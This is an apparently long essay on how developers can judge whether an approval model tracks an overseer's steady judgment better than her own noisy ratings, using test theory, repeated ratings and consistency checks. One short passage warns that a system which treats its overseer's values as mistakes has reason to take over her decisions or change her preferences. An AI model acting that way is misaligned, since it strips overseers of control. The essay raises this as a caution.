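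If we asked the overseer whether she is impatient, her answer would already be in the table, because answering a question is something she does. Her answer is useful only if we assume that she is a good judge of her own mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give reasons for caution about this. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the Armstrong who reviewed bootstrapping.) They cite an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky asked people which choices in a puzzle about gambles were rational, and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants then changed their answers. The paper also cites survey research in which people's account of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

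Armstrong and Mindermann turned the problem into a proof. They describe a person by two things. A reward function $R$ gives a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation, and represents what the person wants. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and blunders. The behaviour itself is a policy $\pi$, which specifies an action for each situation. A pair fits the person if

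$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even if an observer already knows a person's whole policy $\pi$, so that further watching would add nothing, any reward function can fit it, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$. Watching the person therefore rules out no set of values until the observer assumes something about the planner.

Three of the pairs that fit are very simple. Suppose an overseer has to choose between replies A and B, and chooses A.

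| Reading of the overseer | Reward for A | Reward for B | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes A whatever the rewards are |

On the rational reading, she wanted exactly what she did. Any behaviour can be read this way if the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else. On the anti-rational reading, she wanted the opposite and did exactly the wrong thing to get it.

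Nobody believes the anti-rational reading, and scientists usually set such readings aside by preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Take the simplest pair that fits, whatever it is. A few more lines of code apply its planner to its reward function and so produce the policy. A few lines after that turn the policy into any of the readings in the table. For each of them,

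$$K(\text{reading}) \le K(\text{simplest pair that fits}) + c$$

where $c$ stands for those few extra lines. All three readings are thus about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

Simplicity doesn't rule out opposite values even for someone who has somehow found the right description of a person. Define the negative of a planner as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward before using it. Give the negative planner the negative of the true reward function, and the two reversals cancel:

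$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The opposite reading costs only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the true one.

The last step of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is less secure, and they label it a conjecture. They think a sensible description of a person is much more complicated than the readings in the table, so a rule that favours simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A sensible description has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about what counts as irrational. The proof also depends on the choice of programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible description is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a language in which operations such as "take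 the highest" and "reverse the sign" are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference.

I would worry more about the impatient overseer than the anti-rational one. Any reasonable assumption about people rules out someone who pursues the opposite of all her goals. But a developer who wants to correct an overseer's mistakes has to decide whether she is impatient or really prefers the present, and such assumptions don't settle that.

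### Defending modest assumptions about error

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

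Researchers have built systems on this principle. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues infer a person's goal from failed actions as well as successful ones. They assume that people plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. On this assumption, someone who walks to a shop, finds it shut and walks home probably wanted something from the shop and planned badly. An observer who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the walk itself was her goal. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, including overweighting the immediate future.

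Judgmental bootstrapping makes a similar assumption when it treats whatever the fitted weights leave out as error, though its users rarely call this an assumption. Goldberg could test it against the diagnoses by calculating $C$, but a model of an overseer's approval has no such outcome to test it against.

Some assumptions are easy to defend. Few overseers would claim that a reply gets worse because they read it after lunch, or because it appeared second on the screen. Overseers may come to accept other assumptions in a particular case. The developer might describe next year's injuries to the impatient overseer as vividly as this year's, with names and photographs. If her discount disappears, and she agrees that photographs should not change what an injury is worth, it becomes much more plausible that the discount was a mistake. If she still halves the weight of next year's injuries and explains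 that the city owes more to the people who live there now, the developer has good reason to treat the discount as her value. A sceptic would need some reason to claim that the photographs manipulated her or that her explanation is a rationalisation.

Information about how someone reached a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with three kings and two tens, a hand Bob could beat only if he held one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think his confidence means he will win. These opposite wishes lead to the same call. If we could see that she had calculated from the cards and ignored Bob's manner, we could tell that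 she wanted to win. But we would need to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that is much harder to establish for a brain than for a few lines of labelled code.

Christiano thinks simple assumptions about human error are adequate for driving, where most people want roughly the same thing and a missed turn is obviously a mistake. He doubts they would be adequate for designing a city or running a company. An overseer of a general-purpose assistant may have to judge both driving directions and city plans, so one error model is unlikely to suit all of her ratings.

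A wrong error model can also do harm, because a system that treats an overseer's values as mistakes will confidently act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a system is designed to serve someone's preferences and models her as pursuing them badly, it has a reason to take over her decisions. It may also have a reason to change her preferences, since some are much easier to satisfy than others. If flattering replies lead the overseer to approve whatever follows, we cannot tell from her ratings alone whether she enjoys flattery or whether it has impaired her judgment.

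### Splitting the factual part from the value part

Checking the facts can narrow the dispute over the impatient overseer. Perhaps she marks down next year's plan partly because cities cancel plans. Suppose records show that the city cancels one in ten delayed plans for each year of delay. A fully informed judge who cared equally about every injury would then multiply by 0.9 for each year, which is neither a mistake nor a preference for the present. That leaves a factor of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, to explain. If the city cancelled half of its delayed plans each year, her ratings would match those of a perfectly patient judge.

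Bail decisions divide in the same way. In a study that Dhami and Mumpower describe, Dhami and Ayton asked 81 British judges to decide whether to release each of 41 invented defendants, with or without conditions, or keep him in custody. An invented defendant can't abscond, so nobody could score the decisions. Records of real defendants could show how often people of a certain kind fail to appear. But a judge also has to weigh the harm of jailing someone who would have appeared against the harm of releasing someone who absconds. If she thinks them equally bad, she should detain anyone whose chance of absconding is above 50 per cent. If she thinks the needless detention is four times as bad, she should detain only above 80 per cent, where absconding is four times as likely as appearing. Two judges who agree that a defendant has a 60 per cent chance of absconding can therefore disagree about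 bail, and no court record would show that either was wrong.

In the dispute over the Denver police's bullets, where Hammond and Adelman weighted the experts' ratings equally, people at first mixed up value judgments with factual ones. Dhami and Mumpower describe what happened before the psychologists arrived. The police complained that their round-nosed bullets did not reliably stop an attacker from firing back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he said would flatten on impact and so penetrate and ricochet less. Opponents called it an outlawed "dum-dum" bullet. There were public hearings, and both sides found ballistics experts to support them. Everyone argued for or against particular bullets, so people who disagreed about what a bullet should do appeared to be disagreeing about ballistics. Hammond and Adelman thought that policymakers were making ballistics judgments they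 weren't qualified to make, while ballistics experts were making policy poorly.

Their remedy was to have the policymakers choose the three effects that mattered to them, and to have the experts rate the bullets on each effect without saying which bullet the police should buy. Tests on a firing range could not check the choice of effects or the weights. The city council and the police department both accepted the recommended bullet, and the department put it into use.

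The equal weights contributed less to this success than they appear to. The new bullet was better than the old one at stopping an attacker, less likely to cause serious injury and less dangerous to bystanders, so it would have scored higher with any positive weights on those three effects. The weights mattered only for choosing among the possible replacements. Most of the progress came from the experts' ratings, which showed that the city could have more of what each side wanted.

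Equal weights were not neutral among the replacements either. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders overlapped almost perfectly. If two of three equally weighted ratings rise and fall together, whatever they share counts about twice as much as stopping an attacker. The overlap also means that a person's choice of bullet could hardly reveal how much he cared about bystanders as opposed to the attacker's injuries. Mumpower and Hammond had called this kind of result false agreement, where people reach the same judgments with different policies because the features they care about happen to go together. An approval model can falsely agree with its overseer in the same way. If honest replies in its training data were nearly always kind as well, it could weight honesty far more than she does, and the difference would appear only when an honest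 reply would be unkind, as it might be to somebody whose father has died.

Asking the overseer to state her weights would avoid the problem if she knew them. In *A case history of the application of social judgment theory to policy formulation*, Adelman, Stewart and Hammond (1975) argue that discussion often fails to settle policy disputes because people apply their policies inconsistently and cannot describe them accurately. They used computer graphics to make people's judgments explicit while helping an agency form a policy.

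A developer could use the Denver method by collecting separate judgments. One person would estimate whether the blunt reply will hurt the grieving man and whether its information is correct. The overseer would decide how much hurt is acceptable for the sake of candour. If a model predicted the man's reaction better than she did, that would be evidence that it came closer than she did to her informed judgment. Training a reward model on one overall rating rules out this comparison, because the rating combines her guess about his reaction with her view of how much it matters.

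### Can anyone check a moral expert?

The same difficulty arises with people who claim to be good at ethics. To check whether someone gives good moral advice, you apparently need to know already which advice is good, in which case you don't need the adviser. Philosophers call this the credentials problem. It can arise even if moral experts exist, because the difficulty is in recognising them. The philosopher Sarah McGrath contrasts ethics with subjects in which we have some independent check on people's reliability. We can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but no comparable event shows that someone is wrong about euthanasia.

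Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If he is right, an examiner could test a candidate on that theory, but would first have to know which theory is correct. Philosophers have long disagreed about that, as they have about particular cases.

Ethicists who advise hospitals have a practical answer. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* denies that an ethicist's competence depends on settling the debate about ethical theory. Clinical ethicists agree, for example, that a patient who is capable of deciding may refuse all treatment, and that a relative who decides for a patient should express the patient's wishes. Many of their hard cases depend on facts, such as whether the patient is capable of deciding, is in pain, or still wants what an old document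 says. I find this persuasive for the factual questions, where an ethicist may be an expert in much the same way as the Denver ballistics specialists were. I find it less persuasive for the shared principles, because people trained in one profession could agree either because they are right or because they had the same teachers.

Another reply is to test a candidate on easy cases. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing someone for fun is wrong, so an adviser or an approval model that gets such cases wrong has failed. But passing is weak evidence of good judgment in contested cases, which are mainly the ones people want advice about. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* takes a conditional view, on which philosophers don't simply have or lack moral expertise, and offers hypotheses for future research. That direction seems sensible, but an experiment would still need a standard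 for scoring the philosophers' answers.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, contrary to another assumption behind the credentials problem. A student can follow a proof he could never have found, and someone may recognise a good objection to her own view that she could not have thought of herself. An adviser who gives reasons therefore gives a non-expert something to assess, though a clever speaker can make bad reasons sound good. An approval model that returns only a 6 gives the overseer no reasons to assess. If it also pointed her to the message in which the man asked for a blunt answer, she could read it and decide whether to change her 3.

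## Using repeated judgments to test for random error

The overseer could also rate the blunt reply again on another day, without reading anything new. If she gives it a 5 this time, some of the gap between her 3 and the model's 6 was probably due to chance. Repeated ratings let a developer score both her and her approval model against her steady judgment, and they require only her time.

### When the model beats a single rating

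Classical test theory, which psychologists developed to study the accuracy of mental tests, splits an observed score into a stable part and an error that changes from one sitting to the next. For an overseer's rating of a case,

$$X = T + E$$

where $X$ is the rating she gives, $T$ is her steady judgment and $E$ is the occasion error, meaning whatever her tiredness, her mood or the previous case added that day.

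Suppose she rates several hundred cases twice, some weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is her retest reliability, written $\rho$. If the errors are equally large on both occasions, and unrelated to each other and to $T$, the two sets have only $T$ in common, and

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread. If $\rho$ is .70, then 70 per cent of the variance in her ratings comes from lasting differences in how she sees the cases, and 30 per cent comes from the occasion.

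The covariance of $X$ and $T$ is just Var($T$), because the error is unrelated to $T$. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between a single rating and her steady judgment:

$$\mathrm{corr}(X,T) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(T)}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

Nobody can observe $T$, so the developer cannot correlate the model's output $M$ with it directly. He can measure the held-out fit $R$. The model has no way to predict the occasion error in her ratings, so the error lowers $R$ by a factor of $\sqrt{\rho}$ however well the model has learned her steady views. Undoing this gives

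$$\mathrm{corr}(M,T) = \frac{R}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

The model is better than a single rating if $R/\sqrt{\rho}$ is greater than $\sqrt{\rho}$, which simplifies to

$$R > \rho$$

The model beats the overseer if it predicts her ratings better than her own earlier ratings of the same cases do. With $\rho$ at .70, a single rating correlates .84 with her steady judgment. A model with a held-out fit of .75 exceeds that, correlating .90 with her steady judgment, while a model with a fit of .65 falls short at .78.

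This rule follows from test theory. Goldberg came close to stating it when he wrote that ten years of research had produced regressions that predict a judge "at approximately the level of his own reliability". If $R$ is about equal to $\rho$, the model and a single rating predict the judge's steady judgment about equally well.

The rule assumes that the occasion errors are independent of each other and unrelated to the cues or anything else the model uses. The developer must also measure $R$ on cases not used to build the model, and measure $\rho$ on the same cases or a similar mix. Both numbers are also estimates. With 100 cases rated twice, the difference between .75 and .70 has a standard error of about .04, so it could easily be due to chance. The developer would need roughly 250 cases for the difference to reach two standard errors.

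### Agreement between people is not a ceiling

Many machine-learning researchers treat the agreement between human annotators, who label the data, as an upper limit on a model's accuracy. If the same limit applied to one person's agreement with herself, $R$ could never exceed $\rho$ and no approval model could win. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested this belief with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators gave yes-or-no labels to 100 test cases, following the same rule with a lot of randomness. A logistic regression learned from 1,000 other cases, half labelled by each annotator. Over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of .16 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement), while the model agreed with them at about .35.

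Richie and colleagues point out that, because both annotators follow the same rule, the simulation also describes one person who labels the test cases twice. By the derivation above, the real ceiling on $R$ for such a person is $\sqrt{\rho}$, because the model's correlation with her steady judgment cannot exceed 1. Kappa works like a correlation for yes-or-no labels that split evenly, as these do on average, so the ceiling is about .40.

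They then made the simulation harder for the model. They varied how random the annotators were and how far their thresholds differed, and they let the annotators use a second feature that the model could not see. A model that always gave the same answer to the same case beat the annotators' agreement in 26 of 27 combinations. It lost when the annotators were highly consistent, had identical thresholds, and gave the hidden feature half as much weight as the visible one. An overseer who reads more of a conversation than her model does could be in the same position as those annotators.

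Designers of recommender systems, which predict how people will rate films or products, call this limit the magic barrier. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines it as the lowest error to expect from any algorithm, given that users rate inconsistently, and estimates it with users of a commercial film site. In the notation used here, a model that reaches the barrier has an $R$ of $\sqrt{\rho}$. Repeated ratings can also improve the data. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to rate items again, used the new ratings to remove noise from the old ones, and got much more accurate recommendations.

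Some researchers are suspicious of a model that agrees with people better than they agree with themselves. Sifar and Srivastava (2021), in *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, had 58 people choose between safe and risky payoffs, and repeated the choices one or two weeks later. The typical person agreed with their own earlier choices at a kappa of .25, and a standard model of such choices reached .23 on the same data. The model had reached .43 and .51 on data from an earlier forecasting tournament, and Sifar and Srivastava suspected that it had overfitted those data.

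A score above .25 would not be suspicious in itself, since the ceiling is about .50, but their explanation is plausible. Teams that adjust their models after each round of a tournament gradually fit them to the test cases too, which makes $R$ too high. The same problem arises when a developer chooses among many versions of an approval model by their scores on the same held-out ratings.

In published tests, digital twins have predicted people's answers less accurately than people repeated them. A digital twin is a language model that receives a long record of one person's survey answers and predicts that person's other answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that people's repeated answers matched their earlier ones with 81.7 per cent accuracy across 17 tasks, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports 71.7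 per cent accuracy for the basic twins. Most of these tasks were not value judgments.

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own accuracy in repeating their answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study in which this ratio was .86 for questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and .66 for economic games. A good enough model could exceed a ratio of 1, because that is roughly the point where $R$ equals $\rho$.

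### Asking the overseer twice

A model that beats a single rating may still lose to two. Averaging several of her ratings of the same case reduces the occasion error, much as Goldberg's average of 29 psychologists reduced theirs. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at .70, the average of two ratings has a reliability of 1.4/1.7, or .82. The average's correlation with her steady judgment is the square root of this reliability, or .91, slightly higher than the better model's .90. Averaging three ratings would raise the correlation to .94.

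| Retest reliability ρ | R needed to beat one rating | R needed to beat the average of two | Highest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .50 | .58 | .71 |
| .70 | .70 | .76 | .84 |
| .90 | .90 | .92 | .95 |

The model has little room to outperform a very reliable overseer. It has more room when the overseer is unreliable, but a second rating would also improve her judgments more.

A developer with only a few important decisions should therefore consider asking her again before replacing her with the model. The model's advantage is that it can judge thousands of replies she will never see. When both are available, it may be best to combine them. In the example, putting her single rating and the better model's output on the same scale and averaging them gives a correlation of about .93, higher than either alone or than two of her ratings.

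### What repeats imply for one contested case

$R > \rho$ is a result about many cases, and the overseer may still be right about the blunt reply. The same two numbers give an estimate for it. Let the total variance of her ratings be 1. Her departures from the model then have a variance of $1-R^2$. Of this, $1-\rho$ is occasion error, and the remaining $\rho-R^2$ consists of departures she would repeat. The share she would repeat is

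$$w = \frac{\rho-R^2}{1-R^2}$$

With $\rho$ at .70 and $R$ at .75, $w$ is .31. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed and the developer has scaled the model's output to predict the overseer's ratings as well as possible, the best estimate of her steady judgment lies 31 per cent of the way from the model's rating to hers. If the model rates a reply 6 and she rates it 3, the estimate is about 5.1. The developer can check this estimate by asking her again. If she keeps rating the reply 3, her objection is steady, and by this standard the model is wrong about this reply.

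The results for the weaker model conflict. With $R$ at .65, $w$ is .48 and the estimate is about 4.6, which is still slightly nearer to the model's 6 than to her 3. Yet by the rule $R > \rho$, the model does worse than she does. This happens because a correlation measures how well ratings keep cases in proportion and is unaffected by how widely they spread. Occasion error makes the overseer's ratings too extreme, and this counts against her more when the developer measures distance in points. By average squared distance, the model does better if $R^2$ exceeds $2\rho-1$, and with $\rho$ at .70 that requires an $R$ of only about .63. Correlation is the more natural measure if the developer wants to rank replies, and distance if he uses the ratings themselves, for example to block any reply rated below 4.

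### How stable value judgments are

The most detailed evidence on repeated moral judgments comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers swapped the patients from left to right and reordered their features so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. They analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

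In the second study, the patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and obesity. People went against their usual choice at most 1 per cent of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three pairs that divided people. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

These figures understate how often a person's answers on two occasions differ. Someone who makes their less usual choice 14 per cent of the time will give different answers on two random occasions 24 per cent of the time (2 × .14 × .86). Allowing for differences between participants, the figure for the three divisive pairs is roughly 17 to 20 per cent. If the two answers are equally common, 80 per cent agreement corresponds to a correlation of only .60.

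Reliability therefore depends heavily on which cases the developer repeats. If most are easy, $\rho$ will be close to 1 even when the overseer is inconsistent on the hard cases, where she and the model are most likely to disagree. The developer should calculate $R$ and $\rho$ separately for hard cases. This can't be done with the kidney studies, because Boerstler and colleagues measured their models' accuracy on the full range of pairs but people's stability on only six pairs.

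Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the second study, people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice. They also changed more often when a formula fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some people may be indifferent between such patients, in which case choosing one on Monday and the other on Friday isn't a mistake. The steady judgment is then close to an even chance of choosing either patient, so neither the overseer nor a model can match it much better than the other.

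They also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, two models of the same person matched on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs. When the researchers applied the same procedure to an artificial judge that followed a fixed rule perfectly, its models matched on only 89 per cent. More than half of the mismatch between a person's models may therefore come from fitting each model to about 60 choices, rather than from drift in the person's judgments. Models of different people matched on 73 per cent, which suggests that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, though the comparison is a little unfair because these models used all of each person's sessions and so had much more data.

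*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by most of the same researchers, analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also trained models on each person's choices, and one type of neural network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Some of that gap would appear even if the network had learned both groups' steady views equally well, because the answers used to score it were noisier for the least stable group.

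There is less evidence about the judgments that developers use to train chatbots. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two answers to questions from their own chat histories, one written with access to notes about them and one without. Ten people repeated 75 of these comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. When they had first called one answer much better, they chose it again in 34 of 46 comparisons (74 per cent). A reward model predicted 73 per cent of the strong preferences of people whose ratings were not in its training data.

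By the rule, that puts the reward model almost exactly level with a person's own repeated answer. But with 46 comparisons, the true repeat rate could easily be anywhere from 60 to 84 per cent, and the range is wider still because only ten people took part. Despite the tie, the model may still have room to improve. If the repeat rate really is 74 per cent, a perfect model of steady preferences could predict up to about 85 per cent of the answers.

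### Memory, shared moods and changes of mind

An overseer who remembers her first rating may repeat it. Both ratings then contain the same error, so $\rho$ comes out too high and she seems more reliable than she is. Suppose her true reliability is .70 and memory raises the measured figure to .80. A model with an $R$ of .75 then appears to follow her steady judgment less closely than one of her own ratings does, when it actually follows it more closely. Longer gaps and reordered material, as in the kidney studies, make her less likely to remember, but a conversation about a man's dead father is harder to disguise than a table of patients' features.

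Errors in the overseer's ratings can also make the model look better than it is. Suppose she rates all the medical replies late on a Friday, when she is tired and strict. The model learns to predict low ratings for medical replies, and the held-out ones from the same Friday have low ratings too. $R$ rises, even though the model has learned the effect of her mood. If she rates the same replies again on a Tuesday morning, $\rho$ falls, and the model looks better by comparison. Assigning cases to sessions at random prevents this.

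The derivation treats her steady judgment as fixed, so it counts any lasting change of mind as error. Suppose between January and March she comes to think bluntness is kinder than she had believed. Her January and March ratings will then correlate poorly, even if she applied her current view perfectly each time. A model that learned from her January ratings can fit other January ratings well and win under the rule, while approving replies by a standard she has abandoned.

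Three or more sessions help to distinguish gradual change in a person's judgments from random error. Occasion error alone lowers the correlation between every pair of sessions by the same amount, whereas gradual change lowers it more for sessions that are further apart. Keswani and colleagues found a weak pattern consistent with gradual change. Models fitted to two sessions of the same person agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions (the correlation between agreement and elapsed time was −.12). For the least stable participants, models trained on one session also became less accurate on later choices in three of four tests.

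Clear evidence that a person's view has changed does not show which view to use. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues note that these participants may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered most to them. The researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, so they recommend also asking people for their reasons. A developer could also ask the overseer which of her two verdicts she now endorses. Using that verdict as the standard is different from using the average of both.

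### Errors that repeat every time

Repeated judgments cannot reveal a prejudice that affects the overseer's ratings every time. If she always takes two points off a reply written in poor English, the penalty becomes part of her standard, $T$. The penalty raises $\rho$ if it adds to the lasting differences between her ratings, and a model that copies it gets a higher $R$. An overseer who judged replies only by their length could have a $\rho$ near 1, and a model could match her standard just as closely. A developer should therefore not choose overseers by their reliability alone.

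Where outcomes exist, researchers can measure how much of a person's error a model would copy. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, recruited 109 people online to estimate the value of 25 used cars from each car's age and mileage. They fitted a formula to each person's estimates and compared it with the formula that best predicted the actual values. People's estimates differed from those of their own formulas by $1,530 on average, while their formulas' estimates differed from those of the best formula by $3,638. A model of these people would remove the first error and keep the second, which was more than twice as large.

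If an overseer consistently takes two points off a reply for poor English, her repeated ratings of it will look the same as if she were taking them off for cruelty. With no outcome to check against, a developer would need to compare her ratings of different cases to tell which it was, for example by showing her the same reply with its grammar corrected.

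## Testing for consistency

A consistency check tests whether judgments agree under a rule they should obey. For example, a developer can show the overseer a reply and a copy with its grammar corrected. If she accepts that grammar should not affect her approval, she should give both versions the same rating. If she gives the original a 4 and the corrected copy a 6, the developer knows something is wrong, even though nobody knows the right rating.

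### Coherence and correspondence

Kenneth Hammond, one of the psychologists who worked on the Denver bullet dispute, distinguished two standards for judgments. Coherence is how well judgments fit one another under the rules of logic or some other formal model, and correspondence is how well they fit the world. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and a 50 per cent chance of no rain is incoherent whether or not it rains. A forecaster who always gives a 90 per cent chance of rain and a 10 per cent chance of no rain is coherent, but his forecasts for the Sahara will be very inaccurate.

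Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, reports Hammond's claim that conclusions about people's competence depend on which standard a researcher selects. Goldberg tested his psychologists for correspondence when he compared their judgments with the diagnoses. With no outcome to compare against, a developer can still test an overseer and her approval model for coherence. The main checks are:

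- Transitivity. If the overseer prefers reply A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies this test to language models by asking which of two situations is morally worse.
- Irrelevant rewording. "He refused the treatment" and "he did not accept the treatment" should lead to the same verdict.
- Order of presentation. Her choice between two replies should not depend on which one she reads first.
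- Dominance. An option that is better in one respect and no worse in any other should not get a lower rating. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that the language model GPT-3.5-turbo would sometimes grant a defendant bail only after they had added a felony to his record.
- Agreement between methods. If she says that honesty counts twice as much as kindness, her ratings of replies should imply roughly the same weights.

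### What a violation proves

Fluri and colleagues look for mistakes in systems whose answers nobody can verify. They start from a rule that the right answers must obey, whatever those answers are. If a system's answers break the rule, they cannot all be right. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If he puts that second chance at 40 per cent, at least one of his forecasts is wrong, but the rule does not show which.

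A violation also sets a minimum for the size of the error. If the two copies of the reply deserve the same rating, ratings of 4 and 6 mean at least one is off by a point or more. If the verdicts are yes-or-no, exactly one is wrong in every pair where the judge contradicts herself. A judge who does this on 10 of 100 pairs has therefore made at least 10 mistakes in 200 verdicts. On the other 90 pairs, she could be right both times or wrong both times. A judge who never contradicts herself could have an error rate anywhere from zero to 100 per cent.

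Repairing a violation helps a little, even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the developer replaces the 4 and the 6 with two 5s. If the right rating is $t$,

$$(4-t)^2+(6-t)^2 = 2(5-t)^2+2$$

so the total squared error falls by 2 whatever $t$ is. If $t$ is 5, the repair removes all the error. If $t$ is 9, it reduces the total only from 34 to 32.

These results assume that there is a right answer and that it obeys the rule. Fluri and colleagues state the first assumption, since they study cases where the truth exists but is unknown. For approval, whether either assumption holds depends on the standard that defines the right answer. If the overseer always takes points off for poor grammar, the scores of 4 and 6 can both match her steady judgment even though they break the rule. In that case they are mistakes only by some other standard, such as her reflective judgment.

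The rule can also be wrong. An extra conviction normally counts against a defendant who wants bail. But if the file shows that he attended every hearing in the earlier case, the longer record may be a good reason to release him. A developer who counts every such decision as a violation penalises judges for noticing relevant information.

### Four ways to weight nuclear waste sites

Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt tested agreement between methods in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1991). Two hundred people set weights on the features of possible sites for a nuclear waste repository in the United States, using four methods:

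- In the ratio method, a person states how many times more important one feature is than another.
- In the swing method, she imagines a site that is as bad as possible on every feature, and scores how much it would help to move each feature from its worst level to its best.
- In the tradeoff method, she compares two imaginary sites and adjusts one until they seem equally good.
- In the pricing-out method, she states how much money an improvement in each feature would be worth.

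The researchers measured internal consistency by checking whether people's rankings agreed with their numerical answers within the same method. The tradeoff method was the least consistent. The researchers then compared the weights from different methods, and those from pricing out disagreed most with the rest. The ratio and swing methods were quite consistent internally and agreed fairly well with other methods, so a developer with only these two tests would probably have chosen ratio or swing.

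The third test compared people's weights with those given by managers at the Department of Energy. Pricing out matched the managers' weights best, although it had agreed least with the other methods. The ratio and swing methods matched them badly enough that the researchers doubted the usefulness of these methods. This shows that several methods can agree with one another and still disagree with people responsible for the decision. It doesn't show that pricing out produced the right weights, because the managers' weights were also judgments.

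The weight on an attribute should also change with how much the options differ on it. If the costs of the possible sites differ by up to $2 billion instead of $1 billion, the difference between the cheapest and most expensive site matters more, so the weight on cost should rise. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports experiments in which people adjusted their weights too little. They fell less short when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when people stated them as ratios.

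On this check, a model fitted to an overseer's ratings may be more coherent than her own account of her values. But in the study of job seekers that John and Edwards cited, weights that people stated directly predicted their eventual jobs better than regressions on their ratings did. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that people act on the more coherent weights.

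### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

An overseer could pass many consistency checks by giving every reply a 5. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau designed an index that penalises this, in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They reasoned that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when it comes round again. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index divides one by the other:

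$$\mathrm{CWS}=\frac{\text{variation across different cases}}{\text{variation across repeats of the same case}}$$

Suppose the overseer rates three replies twice each. She gives a cruel reply 2 and 3, a dull one 5 and 5, and a helpful one 8 and 7. Her average ratings are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, which have a variance of 6.25. Multiplying by 2, because there are two ratings of each reply, gives 12.5 for the top of the fraction. The variances of her repeated ratings are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, with an average of about 0.33 for the bottom. Her index is 12.5 divided by 0.33, or 37.5. (Statisticians will recognise this as the F-ratio from an analysis of variance.)

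With two ratings of each case, the index is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is retest reliability. A reliability of .70 gives an index of 5.7, and a reliability of .90 gives 19. When overseers judge the same cases, the two measures therefore rank them in the same order, and neither detects an error that an overseer repeats every time.

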